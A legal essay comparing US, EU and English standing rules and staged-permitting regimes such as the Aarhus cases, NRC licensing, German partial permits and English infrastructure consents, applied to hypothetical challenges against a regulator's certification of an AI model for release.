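Environmental groups can also use Regulation 1367/2006, which applies the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental rights, to EU institutions. It lets a group ask the institution that adopted an act to reconsider it, a process called *internal review*. The group must be independent and non-profit, have existed for more than two years and have environmental protection as its primary stated aim. If the institution rejects the request, the group can challenge the rejection in the EU courts. The group does not have to meet the *Plaumann* test, because the rejection is addressed to it.

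Until 2021, this route covered only decisions about individual cases, but an amendment then extended it to acts of general application. Other members of the public can now apply, for example with the support of 4,000 people from at least five member states. Every applicant must still argue that the act breaches environmental law. This can include health concerns, because protecting human health is one of the aims of EU environmental policy. In *TestBioTech* (Case T-33/16, 2018), the General Court held that the Commission had been wrong to exclude health concerns about genetically modified soybeans. A complaint that a regulator had underestimated a model's hacking ability would still fall outside environmental law, and EU law has no general equivalent of this route for AI safety groups.

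### Sufficient interest in England

English law requires a claimant to have a "sufficient interest" in the matter, under section 31(3) of the Senior Courts Act 1981. Bell (2024) shows in *The Resurgence of Standing in Judicial Review* that the courts apply this test differently to different kinds of decision.

If an authority refuses a person's request, usually only that person can challenge the refusal. In one older case, landlords could not contest decisions about their tenants' housing benefit, even though the tenants might have been unable to pay the rent without it. If the authority grants a request, the recipient has no reason to complain, so courts allow some outsiders to challenge the decision. Someone who objected to a building project during the planning process can generally challenge the permission. A crime victim can challenge a decision to release the offender from prison, but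 the Mayor of London could not challenge one out of concern for the city's women. Campaign groups have the best chance when they challenge general policies, because the lawsuit would not disrupt any individual recipient.

Clearing an AI model for release would count as a benefit to its developer, and outsiders' standing to challenge the clearance would depend largely on whether a court thought it was more like a planning decision or a parole decision. If the public could comment on the evaluation report, a safety group that had commented would have a strong argument for standing based on the planning cases. In America, too, early participation can determine who may sue later, as it did in the nuclear-waste case *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), though under a statute rather than Article III.

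The Good Law Project, a campaign group that often sues the British government, had standing in 2021 to challenge the government's general failure to publish pandemic contracts promptly, but lacked it in 2022 to challenge contracts worth about £15 million for antibody tests. Local Government Lawyer (2022) reports that the judge in the 2022 case considered the merits, the legal context, the effect on the claimant, the gravity of the breach, other possible claimants and the claimant's own position. The contracts had not affected the group in any tangible way, and the judge held that it could not give itself standing by writing very broad aims into its constitution. He also gave little weight to the fact that the competing companies had not sued.

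### One attack and five claimants

Suppose the law forbids releasing a model without a certificate from a public regulator. The regulator mistakenly tests an old version of a model, reports that the model cannot break into computer networks, and certifies it. The developer releases the current version, and three weeks later a user gets it to break into a bank. Five outsiders ask a court to annul the certificate. The certificate is reviewable, and all five sue within the time limit. In the European version, the regulator is an EU body, because national standing rules would apply to a challenge against a national regulator.

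The *customer* is a law firm that relied on the certificate and has since paid experts to check its own systems. An American court would accept that the firm has lost money, but annulling the certificate would not refund the experts' fees. The firm would need to show a continuing loss that annulment could end. In the EU, *Plaumann* defeats the claim because any business could have bought the model. The English cases on users conflict. Some courts have accepted without argument that potential users of a public service have standing, but in one contract case, having school-age children near the proposed school was not enough to give a mother standing.

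The *competitor* spent heavily on safeguards and is losing sales to a model that should not be on the market. This is the best American claim of the five, because the injury is financial and annulment would remove the rival product. The competitor's interests must also arguably be among those the statute protects, which could be hard to show if the statute protects only public safety. EU courts have sometimes granted competitors standing, mainly in state subsidy cases, if they took part in the procedure and the decision seriously damaged their market position. An English court would probably hear the claim, since competing businesses are the natural claimants in contract cases.

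The *hacked bank* has the worst injury, but its claim is difficult under American law. The regulator will say that a criminal caused the loss. The bank can answer that the attack was a predictable result of the report's error, because the report was wrong about the ability the criminal used. That answer is weaker if the criminal could have used several other models instead. The bank must also show that annulment would help now that the attack is over. Under an older rule repeated in *Lujan*, past exposure to unlawful conduct is not enough for an injunction without continuing effects, so the bank needs evidence that another attack is likely.

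The bank could sue the attacker or the developer for damages, but that would not challenge the certificate. In the EU, it would struggle to meet the *Plaumann* test, because nothing distinguished it from any other bank on the day of certification. It could claim compensation from the regulator without meeting that test, but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of its rights and a direct causal link. The bank seems to have a better chance of standing in England, because it resembles the victims in the parole cases.

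The *safety charity* was the first to spot the mistake in the report. In America, neither its expertise nor the money it spent on the analysis gives it standing. It could sue on behalf of a member who would have standing, so recruiting the bank as a member would help. In the EU, it fails the *Plaumann* test, and the Aarhus route does not cover cyberattacks. In England, it would do better to challenge the regulator's practice of testing outdated versions than to challenge this one certificate.

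The *worried citizen* lacks standing almost everywhere. American courts call this complaint a generalised grievance, and the Supreme Court endorsed Justice Scalia's blunt version of the standing question, "What's it to you?" An English citizen might have standing to challenge a general policy that affects everybody, or a certificate on which the law had allowed the public to comment.

| Claimant | United States | European Union | England |
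|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Breaks at redress: annulment does not refund past costs | Breaks at individual concern | Uncertain: the cases on users conflict |
| Competitor | Probably survives, if the statute protects its interests | Breaks at individual concern, unless it took part and lost heavily in the market | Probably survives |
| Hacked bank | May break at causation, and at redress unless another attack is likely | Breaks at direct and individual concern | Probably survives |
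| Safety charity | Breaks at injury, unless it sues for an injured member | Breaks at individual concern; the Aarhus route does not apply | Uncertain: better against a general testing policy |
| Worried citizen | Breaks at injury | Breaks at individual concern | Probably breaks at sufficient interest |

### Before and after the release

If the same people sued after the certificate but before the release, the bank's case would be much weaker. The bank would have to predict that the developer would release the model, that some user would use it to commit a crime, and that the user would choose this bank. Each prediction depends on a stranger's decision. The release would confirm the first prediction and the attack would confirm the other two, but by then the bank would find it harder to show that annulment would help it.

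The best time to bring a claim based on physical or financial danger may therefore be shortly after release, when evidence of the threat exists but the damage has not yet happened. *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that under that decision a risk of future harm may support a claim for an injunction but not, by itself, a claim for damages. The bank would still need to show that the risk was serious and imminent.

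Procedural and informational claims are easier at the report stage because the breach has already happened. If a statute requires publication by 1 March and nothing appears, an outsider who needs the report can sue on 2 March without predicting what the developer or any criminal will do. The voters in *Akins* did not have to show that the missing information would change an election. But a successful plaintiff gets only the document or a fresh evaluation, and the release may still go ahead.

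The relaxed American standing rule for procedural rights is also easier to apply to dams than to software. It helps people with a concrete interest near the danger, and a model on the internet has no physical neighbours. A court could treat everyone as a neighbour, which would make the limit meaningless, or it could treat nobody as one. A better approach would be to look for the people whose systems the model is most likely to damage. Google is closer to being a neighbour than most, because OpenAI used its Chrome browser as a target when testing GPT-6.2 Astra. If a public agency had skipped a compulsory test of a model's ability to attack Chrome, Google could at least point to a specific interest that the test was meant to protect.

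### Restriction and release

If the regulator refuses the certificate, the developer can sue in all three systems with hardly any argument about standing. It is the object of the decision in America, the addressee in the EU and the person refused a benefit in England. Its loss is immediate and direct, whereas a bank endangered by a release has to show how the release would harm it through the choices of other people, including criminals.

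A customer who wants the model has a weaker claim to standing than the developer. American courts often grant customers standing, so a security company that lost access to a useful tool would have a decent case. In the EU, *Plaumann* would again be an obstacle. In England the company would probably fail for the same reason as the landlords, while a victim of the model might be allowed to challenge its release. English law favours the developer over outsiders in general, but it does not consistently favour outsiders who want access over those who fear harm.

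This asymmetry can reasonably be defended. When the state refuses permission, it stops a particular person from doing something, and that person should be able to make the state justify its decision. People who object to what others may do can go to the regulator or the legislature. In the mifepristone case, the Supreme Court warned that if doctors could sue over lax safety rules, firefighters could contest building codes and teachers could contest immigration policy, until almost anyone could challenge almost any government action. Lawsuits also burden the person who received permission. Bell describes the burdens on a prisoner when an outsider contests his release, including delay, legal costs and the exposure of private documents. An AI company can bear the legal costs more easily, but a long delay could still ruin a product that the company expects to replace within months.

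Those who can easily establish standing have no reason to challenge an unlawful approval. Bell makes the same point about permissions generally, since the beneficiary will not challenge a decision in its favour, however serious the legal error. As a result, courts will correct overly strict refusals much more often than overly lax approvals, which would give a regulator that wants to stay out of court a reason to approve.

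Fear of blame pushes the other way, since officials do not want to have approved a model that later brings down a hospital. But this fear works best when people can trace a disaster to a particular approval. It does little about a badly run test that never becomes public. Telling objectors to go to the legislature does little about such a test either, because they may not know there is anything to object to.

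The US Supreme Court has rejected the argument that a plaintiff should have standing because otherwise nobody could sue. I would not expect it to rule differently in an AI case.

The objection is convincing against the worried citizen, who could otherwise contest every release, but much less so against the bank. Bell suggests that English courts start from a liberal standing rule for permissions and narrow it only to a group that is clearly identifiable and motivated to raise the full range of legal errors. For a model good at hacking, the group might include banks, hospitals and makers of widely used software. An English court could adopt that rule on its own, but in an American federal court, a hospital in the group would still have to show that the release was likely to harm it.

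## How staged permitting divides rights between stages

In the central case, an outsider can contest the evaluation report but not the release. Governments have long permitted factories, landfills and power stations in a similar way. They make one decision about a project's effects on its surroundings and another about whether it may go ahead. Bulgaria had a system very close to the central case, and an international committee found that it broke a treaty.

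### Bulgaria's closed second stage

The treaty was the Aarhus Convention, whose Article 6 covers decisions to permit listed activities such as chemical plants, landfills and nuclear reactors. Under Article 9(2), people with a sufficient interest (or, in some countries, an impaired right) must be able to challenge the legality of those decisions before a court or another independent body.

The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee examines complaints that a country has broken the treaty. It cannot annul a permit, and its findings go to a meeting of the member countries for endorsement. In *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee 2004–2025*, Schneider and Andrusevych (2026) regard endorsed findings as legally binding on every member country.

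In February 2011 the Balkani Wildlife Society, a conservation group, complained to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee about Bulgaria. According to *Решение и препоръки по отношение на известие ACCC/C/2011/58* (2013), a Bulgarian translation of the Committee's findings, Bulgaria approved projects in two steps. The environmental authorities first issued an environmental impact assessment (EIA) decision, which interested people could challenge within 14 days of its publication. The group did not complain about this step. The EIA decision bound both the developer and the authority that issued the construction permit, and that authority could not issue a permit without an EIA decision.

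Few outsiders could challenge the second step, the permit. The planning statute let the developer, the landowner and directly affected neighbours contest a construction permit. It had no provision for challenges to operating permits, but the courts let the owners of affected and neighbouring property bring them. A conservation group could therefore contest the assessment but not the permit.

Land-use plans were harder to challenge. They needed a strategic environmental assessment (SEA) statement, which the courts often refused to review because it was only a preparatory act. Bulgarian law allowed people to challenge the statement later, as part of a challenge to the plan itself, but the planning statute barred all challenges to general plans, and only property owners in or near the area could challenge detailed ones. In 2004 an environmental group challenged a building plan for the Golden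 Sands seaside resort because the plan affected a nature park. The court turned the group away because it was not an "interested party".

The Committee found in September 2012 that Bulgaria had broken Article 9(2). As Schneider and Andrusevych summarise the reasoning, the public had nothing to challenge if the authorities issued a permit without the legally required EIA decision. The public also could not challenge a final permit for departing from the EIA decision. If the decision had required a filter on a chimney, for example, and the permit had left it out, a conservation group could not have taken the omission to court. For some tourism projects, an SEA statement could replace the EIA decision, leaving the public nothing to challenge at any stage.

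Bulgaria did not change its law in response. The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *First progress review of the implementation of decision V/9d* (2015) records Bulgaria's argument that the public did not need to challenge permits because they could already challenge the EIA decision, which had to be in force before the authorities could issue a permit. Bulgaria also argued that inspectors could stop illegal building work and that the public could ask them to.

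Probably the best argument for closing the second stage to challenge is that if a permit only carries out an assessment the public could already contest, a second lawsuit adds little but delay. But Bulgaria was asking conservation groups to trust that every permit followed the assessment. They could ask an inspector to act, but that was a poor substitute for going to court. In a British case, the Committee held that a right to ask an authority to act is not a right to challenge.

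The Bulgarian courts were divided. In 2009 the Supreme Administrative Court let an environmental group contest a general plan and said that the statute needed changing. The Balkani group counted three later rulings that allowed challenges to general plans and six that refused challenges to plans or construction permits. In October 2015 the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee concluded that Bulgaria had taken no significant steps and that its legislation was substantively unchanged.

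The Bulgarian permit was a public act that a court could review once the law allowed it, whereas a company's decision to release a model is a private act. Article 9(3) of the Convention also requires some way to challenge private acts that break environmental law. Schneider and Andrusevych cite a Polish case in which the Committee applied this even to a forest management plan written by a private owner. A legislature could give outsiders a similar right against an AI developer that broke a release rule, but the Convention covers only environmental law.

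### Which questions belong to which stage

The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee (2007) had already set out how staged decisions should work when it considered a case about a landfill near the Lithuanian village of Kazokiškės. A residents' association had complained that the authorities did not involve the public properly and that residents could not appeal in court.

The Convention requires public participation "when all options are open". The Committee held that a country may settle the options one after another, such as the method of disposal, then the site, then the technology, provided that the public can take part while each option is still open. The country therefore need not reopen every earlier choice at each stage, such as whether it needs a landfill at all, although a literal reading could require this. In Schneider and Andrusevych's account, a country fails this test if it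 first consults the public after choosing a landfill over an incinerator, and then offers only two possible sites. The sequence must also be clear enough for people to know what each decision will settle. The Committee added that ten working days was too short a time to study the documents for a major landfill.

The Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *Compliance by the European Community with its obligations under the Convention* (2008) covers a complaint by the same association about the European Community. The Committee accepted that each stage may deal only with issues within the option chosen earlier, and that countries have some discretion over which stage deals with which question. In a later Irish case, it said the public has no right to revisit rejected options if it could take part when the authorities rejected them.

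A document can count as a stage whatever its official name. At Roșia Montană in Romania, a mining project needed a certificate releasing the site from archaeological protection. The Committee treated the certificate as part of the staged decision because it significantly changed what the environmental assessment was about. An AI regulator's ruling that a model falls outside a risk category could also count as a stage for this reason, even if the law presented it as a preliminary formality.

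Staging can also delay public participation and access to a court until it is too late. Slovakia offered public participation on the Mochovce nuclear plant only after it had issued the construction permit. The authority could still have refused permission to operate, but the Committee thought this unrealistic once the plant was built. It also noted that a court would face considerable pressure not to stop such a project. In the companion to the Lithuanian case, the Committee said that access to a court comes too late if it is available only after construction has begun.

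A country may still postpone a challenge to the early report. In an Armenian mining case, the Committee accepted that the public could not challenge an expert environmental conclusion on its own, as long as a court could examine the conclusion in a case about the mining licence. In a Czech case, it accepted a similar rule for binding EIA statements, provided challengers could still raise every relevant claim and get a timely remedy, including an injunction where appropriate.

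The Committee's findings therefore treat the two stages differently. A court can review both the report and the permit only after the permit has been issued. If a legal system allows only one lawsuit, there is a better case for holding it at the permit stage, as long as that isn't too late for the lawsuit to make a difference.

A developer may evaluate an AI model before deciding what safeguards the product will have or who will have access. The Committee considered a similar problem when the Czech authorities assessed a nuclear plant without knowing which reactor the company would choose. The authorities assumed a range of designs, which planners call an "envelope". The Committee allowed this provided that the public could take part again when the authorities considered the exact design.

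### Who is bound by an early decision

In *Gruber* (Case C-570/13, 2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an early-stage decision that some affected people could not challenge. Karoline Gruber owned land next to a planned retail park in Klagenfurt, Austria. In 2010 the regional government issued a *screening decision*, which determines whether a project needs an environmental impact assessment (EIA). It found that the retail park did not need one. Under Austrian law the developer, certain public bodies and the municipality could contest that decision, but neighbours could not.

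Gruber then objected to the permit for building and running the retail park. She argued that the authorities should have carried out an EIA and had used faulty data when they decided against one. They replied that the screening decision was final and bound her, although she had never been able to contest it.

The Court held that EU law did not allow this. If Gruber belonged to the public concerned and met the national standing test, she had to be able to contest the screening decision, either directly or in a case against the permit. Otherwise the decision could not bind her. Austria could therefore choose the stage at which neighbours could challenge the decision, but it had to allow a challenge at one of them.

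*Gruber* would protect an outsider who gains standing only at a later stage. Suppose that only developers may contest an AI regulator's finding that a model is low-risk, and that the regulator later licenses the model based on that finding. If the same principle applied, a hospital with standing to contest the licence could also challenge the finding. But in *Gruber* the court interpreted a directive on environmental assessment, so the hospital could rely on the case directly only if the AI statute included a similar right of access to a court.

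In *Djurgården* (Case C-263/08, 2009), the Court held that the public concerned must have access to a court whatever part they had played in the permit procedure, because giving an opinion and seeking legal review serve different purposes. The case involved a local association that objected to a tunnel for electric cables in Stockholm. Swedish law let an environmental association appeal only if it had at least 2,000 members, and the government acknowledged that only two associations did. The Court rejected this rule as too restrictive.

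The Court went further in *Stichting Varkens in Nood* (Case C-826/18, 2021), about the expansion of a Dutch pig farm. Anyone could comment on the draft permit, but generally only people who had commented could later sue. The Court held that the Netherlands could not impose this condition on environmental organisations that belonged to the public concerned, even with an exception for those with a good excuse. It could impose the condition on other people, whose right to comment under Dutch law went beyond what the Convention required, if it made an exception for those who could not reasonably be blamed for not commenting.

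The Compliance Committee takes a similar view. Schneider and Andrusevych report that the Committee found the Czech Republic in breach for making environmental groups' standing depend on earlier participation, and that in a Bulgarian case it rejected such a condition as a general rule. In a French case, it said that taking part does not automatically give anyone standing.

There are reasonable grounds for a rule that people must object early. An authority that hears an objection before deciding can fix the problem easily, while an objector who saves it for court may be trying to cause delay. But the rule favours companies and well-funded groups that can monitor every consultation. A hospital that first learns of a model's defects after release would have had no reason to comment on an evaluation report months earlier.

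### American nuclear plants

American nuclear licensing makes early participation far more important. Companies used to need one permit to build a plant and a separate licence to run it, and opponents could raise major safety issues after the company had spent billions. One utility completed the Shoreham plant on Long Island but never ran it commercially. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted a new licensing system, 10 CFR Part 52, which settles most questions before construction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to overhaul its rules, so some details below may change.

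A company can start by applying for an *early site permit*, which settles whether a site is suitable for a reactor and lasts between 10 and 20 years. If the company has not yet chosen a reactor, it can give limits that any eventual design would have to meet, much like the Czech envelope.

The company then applies for a *combined licence*, which authorises construction and, if the finished plant passes specified inspections and tests, operation. A company that skipped the optional site permit can seek approval of the site at this stage. People whose interests the project may affect normally have 60 days from the official notice to ask to intervene. They must show standing and raise at least one specific, supported objection, called a *contention*.

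If the company already has a site permit, the NRC treats the questions decided in the permit proceeding as resolved. An intervener can still argue that the reactor does not fit the limits in the permit, or that the company has not met the permit's conditions. An intervener can also raise environmental issues that the earlier proceeding did not resolve, and significant new environmental information can reopen a question that it did. An intervener may also oppose a *variance*, a requested departure from the site permit.

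Before the company loads fuel, the NRC offers one more hearing. It announces the planned operation at least 180 days ahead, and people whose interests may be affected have 60 days to respond. They must make an initial showing that the plant does not, or will not, meet one of the acceptance criteria in the licence, and show how this would endanger the public. They cannot argue that the criteria were too weak, although they can petition the NRC separately to change them. The NRC may let the plant start operating while the hearing continues.

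Opponents argued that a hearing this narrow violated the Atomic Energy Act. In *Nuclear Information Resource Service v. NRC* (1992), the full federal appeals court in Washington upheld the system, and Congress wrote its main features into law the same year. The court's position is easier to accept because the public could contest the criteria before construction. An opponent may still struggle at the last hearing, since the company holds most of the evidence about how it built the plant.

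The Supreme Court's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) shows what happens to outsiders who miss the early stage or are refused entry to it. In 2021 the NRC licensed a company to store spent nuclear fuel in west Texas for 40 years. Texas had commented on the draft environmental impact statement but had not tried to intervene. Fasken, a local landowner with oil and gas interests, had asked to intervene, but the NRC refused.

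Texas and Fasken both sued to overturn the licence, arguing that the NRC had no power to license private storage away from a reactor. The statute governing these lawsuits gives a "party aggrieved" 60 days to go to court. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that only the applicant and successful interveners count as parties to a licensing proceeding. Texas had only sent comments, so it was not a party. The NRC had refused to let Fasken intervene. Fasken could challenge that refusal, and had already done so in another court and lost, but it could not challenge the licence. The Court did not decide whether the NRC had the power to issue the licence.

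Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, thought that Texas and Fasken had done enough to count as parties and objected to letting an agency control who could take it to court. His objection would be serious for AI licensing. If a regulator could decide which critics joined the evaluation proceeding, and only those critics could sue over the licence, the regulator would have considerable influence over whether it was sued. The majority answered that a court can review a refusal to admit somebody. But in that review the court considers whether the person met the admission rules, not the licence itself.

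### German partial permits

Germany's Federal Immission Control Act, which covers pollution and noise from industrial plants, lets an authority approve a project in parts. A company may get a *partial permit* to build the foundations before it has finalised the machinery. The authority must first make a provisional assessment of the whole plant and find no obstacle that would certainly prevent it. It can depart from this assessment if the facts or the law change, or if its later, more detailed checks lead to a different conclusion. A company can also ask for a *preliminary decision* on a single question, such as the site.

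In the full permit procedure, the authority displays the documents for a month and anyone may object. Objections are due within two weeks after the display ends, or within a month for plants under the EU's industrial emissions rules. People whose rights the permit may infringe normally have one month from notification to sue, although some states require an internal appeal first. Recognised environmental associations can sue without showing that the permit infringes their own rights.

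Under section 11 of the Act, once a partial permit or preliminary decision can no longer be appealed, objectors to later permits cannot rely on facts that they raised in time at the earlier stage or could have raised from the documents on display. For example, someone who could have learned from those documents that a chimney would be too short cannot raise this objection two permits later. Section 11 does not bar the objection if the documents did not show the chimney's height.

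German law used to go further and bar objectors from raising arguments in court that they had not made to the authority. In *Commission v Germany* (Case C-137/14, 2015), the EU Court of Justice held that this broke EU rules on environmental assessment and industrial emissions, though a country may still bar arguments made abusively or in bad faith. Section 11 has a stronger justification, because the objector could have challenged the earlier permit in court before it became final. It is less certain how much of Section 11 can still apply to projects under those rules after the judgment.

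The German courts worked out much of the constitutional basis for these rights in a dispute over the Mülheim-Kärlich nuclear plant. Its licences came under the Atomic Energy Act, which has a similar system of partial permits and a rule like section 11. After the first partial permit of 1975, the company moved the reactor building about 70 metres for geological reasons and changed its layout. The authority let the work continue without inviting new public objections.

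A woman who lived a few kilometres away asked the Federal Constitutional Court to intervene after the lower courts refused to halt construction. She lost in December 1979, but the Court held that the rules on public participation helped the state carry out its constitutional duty to protect life and health. An authority that ignored those rules could therefore violate a neighbour's fundamental rights. Two judges dissented because they thought the majority had applied this principle too weakly in her case.

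In *Sasbach* (1982), the same court accepted that the law could bar late objections to a nuclear plant. The two decisions are consistent, because an early deadline is easier to defend if the authority ran the early procedure properly.

The Mülheim-Kärlich plant started up in 1986. In September 1988 the Federal Administrative Court annulled its first partial permit, in a dispute over the changed design and the earthquake risk, and the plant never ran again. The case shows that skipping a round of objections can harm developers as well as outsiders. The authority avoided one by treating the new building as covered by the old permit, and the company was left with a plant it could not use.

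### English infrastructure projects

Under the Planning Act 2008, a minister approves major English infrastructure in two stages. The first is a *national policy statement*, which might set out, for example, the need for more airport capacity and where to build it. The minister must consult the public, publish an assessment of the policy's sustainability and put the statement before Parliament. In the second stage, a developer applies for *development consent* for its project. People who register their views can take part in the examination of the application.

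The minister must generally follow the policy statement when deciding an application, with exceptions, including when a project's harm would outweigh its benefits. The minister may disregard objections to the merits of the policy. At the consent stage, a resident can complain about noise from a runway, but probably won't succeed by arguing that the country doesn't need one.

The Act gives challengers six weeks to seek judicial review of the policy statement and a separate six weeks after the consent. They must show the same "sufficient interest" each time. Waiting for the consent is risky for anyone whose complaint is about the policy. In the litigation over the Thames Tideway sewer, the courts did not let campaigners challenging the consent dispute the need for the tunnel, because a policy statement had already established it.

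Suing too soon does not work either. In 2017 the High Court rejected a challenge by the London borough of Hillingdon and others to the government's choice of a third runway at Heathrow, because the minister had not yet adopted the policy statement. He adopted it in June 2018, and opponents sued again. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that he had wrongly ignored the Paris climate agreement. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in December 2020, partly because the airport would still need development consent and the minister would apply the climate rules in force at that stage.

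Heathrow's opponents could answer the objection that their case came too early or too late, because the Act set a six-week limit for bringing it. But that limit only governs when a case starts. The Heathrow case took two and a half years, which is tolerable when nobody has begun to build the runway but far too slow for an AI model.

If circumstances change, an opponent can ask the minister to review the policy statement. Under the Act, the minister must consider whether there has been a significant, unanticipated change that would have made the policy materially different. Someone who disagrees with the minister's response can seek judicial review of it, again within six weeks.

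| Stage | What it settles | Who may take part | Who may sue, and by when | What is then closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US early site permit | Whether the site is suitable | Anyone may comment; affected people may ask to intervene | Parties, within 60 days of the final order | Resolved site questions, barring significant new information or a departure from the permit |
| US combined licence | Design, construction and the tests for operation | As above | As above | The adequacy of the tests |
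| US pre-operation hearing | Whether the finished plant meets its criteria | Affected people who can show a failure and its danger | As above | Compliance with the criteria at start-up |
| German partial permit | One part of the plant, with a provisional view of the whole | Anyone may object in the full procedure | People whose rights are at stake and recognised associations, usually within one month | Facts that the objector raised, or could have raised from the displayed file |
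| Later German permit | The remaining parts and operation | As above | As above | The matters decided in that permit |
| English national policy statement | Need and general policy, sometimes the location | Anyone may answer the consultation | Anyone with a sufficient interest, within six weeks | The legality of the policy and, largely, its merits |
| English development consent | The particular project | People who register their views | As above | The legality of the consent |

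### When closing the later stage is defensible

All three regimes stop opponents from reopening some questions settled at an earlier stage, but none rules out every later challenge. An opponent of an American reactor can still show that the finished plant fails its tests, and German and English opponents can sue over the later permit. Bulgaria gave conservation groups neither option. The comparison suggests four conditions that a legislature should meet before it lets an evaluation report settle questions about a later release.

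Outsiders need notice that the report will be decisive. If a regulator announced only that it was "consulting on test results", a hospital would not know from this that it was about to lose its only chance to contest a model. The English six-week limits are harsh, but a campaigner can find out what each one covers. The Lithuanian findings support the same requirement, because people cannot object at the right stage if the authorities have not explained the order of the stages.

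Outsiders also need a full record while they can still act on it. Section 11 of the German Act has the fairest version of the rule against late objections, since it bars only objections based on facts that the objector could have found in the displayed documents. Applied to AI, it would let an outsider object to a dangerous capability after release if the developer had left it out of the public report. It would also give developers a reason to disclose more, because it would protect them only from objections that outsiders could have based on that report. Publishing the report on launch day, as with the GPT-6 Astra card, would leave outsiders no earlier stage at which to object.

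The early stage must give *standing to the same people* who would otherwise have it later. This condition comes from *Gruber* and is the hardest for an AI regime to meet. A retail park's neighbours own land beside it from the start, but the hacked bank in the previous section would probably have lacked standing in an American federal court at the report stage. If the law then closed the release stage to challenges because somebody could have contested the report, the bank would lose a right it had never been able to use. The problem is worse under *NRC v. Texas* where a statute limits lawsuits to people the regulator has already admitted to its proceedings.

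A legislature could solve part of the problem by granting standing at the report stage to groups likely to face the risk, such as banks and hospitals, or to associations that represent them. German law gives similar standing to recognised environmental associations. But American federal courts would still require a concrete injury, so the legislature may have to keep a later challenge open for people whom the release harms.

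Finally, there must be *no material change* between the report and the release. At Mülheim-Kärlich, the company moved a building by 70 metres. An AI developer might train the model further, remove a safeguard or offer the public a model that was tested for use by a small group of security researchers. Any of these changes could make the earlier findings a poor guide to the release, even if they were right at the time.

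This condition cannot work if nobody can challenge the release, because somebody has to be able to ask whether anything has changed. The American pre-operation hearing is a workable model for allowing this without repeating the whole evaluation. An outsider could argue only that the released version differs from the tested one, that the developer has not kept to the conditions in the report, or that significant new information has appeared. The regulator could reject weak claims quickly, and a court could review the rejection.

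A developer might reasonably object that it changes its models constantly and would never be free of litigation. The law would need a threshold, as the NRC's rules have, that covers a large gain in hacking ability but not a change in the model's tone. The outsider would then have to show that the change crossed the threshold, which would require the release record.

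## What happens when the report is wrong or out of date

An evaluation report may be wrong from the start, or it may go out of date because the developer changes the model or someone learns something new about it. An outsider can use such a defect against the release in three ways. A court may annul the report, which can leave the release without a legal basis. The outsider may challenge the release itself and attack the report as part of that challenge. Or new information may create a duty to supplement the report before the release goes ahead.

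### When the release loses its basis

The European Court of Justice has said that a judgment annulling an act is retroactive in principle, although the Court can limit its effect in time. If the annulment is retroactive, a release that depended on the annulled report is in much the same position as one that never had a report. The Court's *Wells* (2004) shows what can follow.

Delena Wells lived on a road between the two halves of Conygar Quarry in England. The authorities had permitted mining there in 1947, but the quarry had long been out of use when she bought her house in 1984. Under a law of 1991, the owners could reopen it only after the authorities registered the old permission and set new conditions. The minister imposed 54 conditions in June 1997 and left some details to the local authority, which approved them on 8 July 1999. Neither the minister nor the local authority considered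 whether the project needed an environmental impact assessment, although the site was environmentally very sensitive.

On 10 June 1999 Wells asked the minister to revoke or change the permission. He eventually refused, and the British government argued that she should have challenged the 1997 decision in time. The Court rejected this because the last stage of the procedure still had four weeks to run when she wrote. It held that the authorities had to do everything within their powers to make up for the missing assessment. That could include suspending or revoking the permission while they carried one out, if English law allowed it. Alternatively, Wells could agree to claim compensation. The Court accepted that a halt would hurt the quarry's owners, but said she could still hold the state to its duty.

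The duty to undo the effects of a breach applies across EU law, so an outsider could try to rely on *Wells* if a regulator had skipped a compulsory AI evaluation. But if the company released the model without a regulator's permission, there would be no permission to revoke, and the regulator would need a separate power to order the model's withdrawal.

American courts may leave an approval standing even when the report behind it is flawed. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, wrote an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. An appeals court annulled both the statement and the approval because it held that the Board should have looked harder at the extra oil drilling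 and refining the railway might encourage.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that the Board did not have to study the effects of separate drilling and refining projects. It added that a deficient statement does not necessarily require a court to overturn the approval, unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project if the statement had contained more information. This could mean either that the error was harmless and the challenger loses, or that the agency must correct the report while the approval stays in force.

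Outsiders have a stronger challenge when a report is missing than when it is poor. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) notes that courts typically annul a decision if the agency made it without an environmental review. But if an AI regulator had run 19 of 20 required tests, an American challenger would probably have to explain why the missing test might have changed the result.

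### Incidental challenges that come too late

TWD, a German maker of polyamide and polyester yarn, received public aid between 1981 and 1983, including a subsidy of DM 6.12 million. In May 1986 the European Commission decided that the aid was unlawful and told Germany to recover it. The German government sent TWD a copy of the decision that September and pointed out that the company could challenge it before the European Court, but TWD did not. In March 1987 Germany revoked the certificates on which the subsidy depended. TWD then sued in a German court, arguing that the Commission's decision was at least partly unlawful.

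In *TWD Textilwerke Deggendorf GmbH v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (1994), the European Court of Justice held that TWD was too late to contest a Commission decision in a German court. TWD had known all about the decision and could "without any doubt" have challenged it directly within the time limit. Letting the company raise the same objection in a later case would defeat that time limit. The German court therefore had to treat the decision as binding.

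The Court distinguished an earlier case, *Universität Hamburg* (1983), in which a national authority had refused a university's application to import something duty-free. The authority had relied on a Commission decision addressed to all the member states. The refusal was the only measure addressed to the university, so the university could challenge the Commission's decision when it contested the refusal in court.

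This has a strange consequence. The Advocate General's opinion for the European Court of Justice records TWD's complaint that somebody with a direct right to sue would have two months to use a difficult and costly procedure, while somebody without that right could use a simpler and cheaper one with no time limit.

TWD lost anyway, and the paradox would favour many outsiders in an AI case. The *Plaumann* test stops most of them from suing directly over an EU regulator's certificate for a particular model, so they could still contest the certificate incidentally when challenging a later decision. The developer could not, because it would clearly have had the right to sue at the start. An outsider with doubtful standing would be wise to sue early and risk losing on standing. Any outsider must still challenge the later decision within that decision's time limit.

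### The duty to supplement

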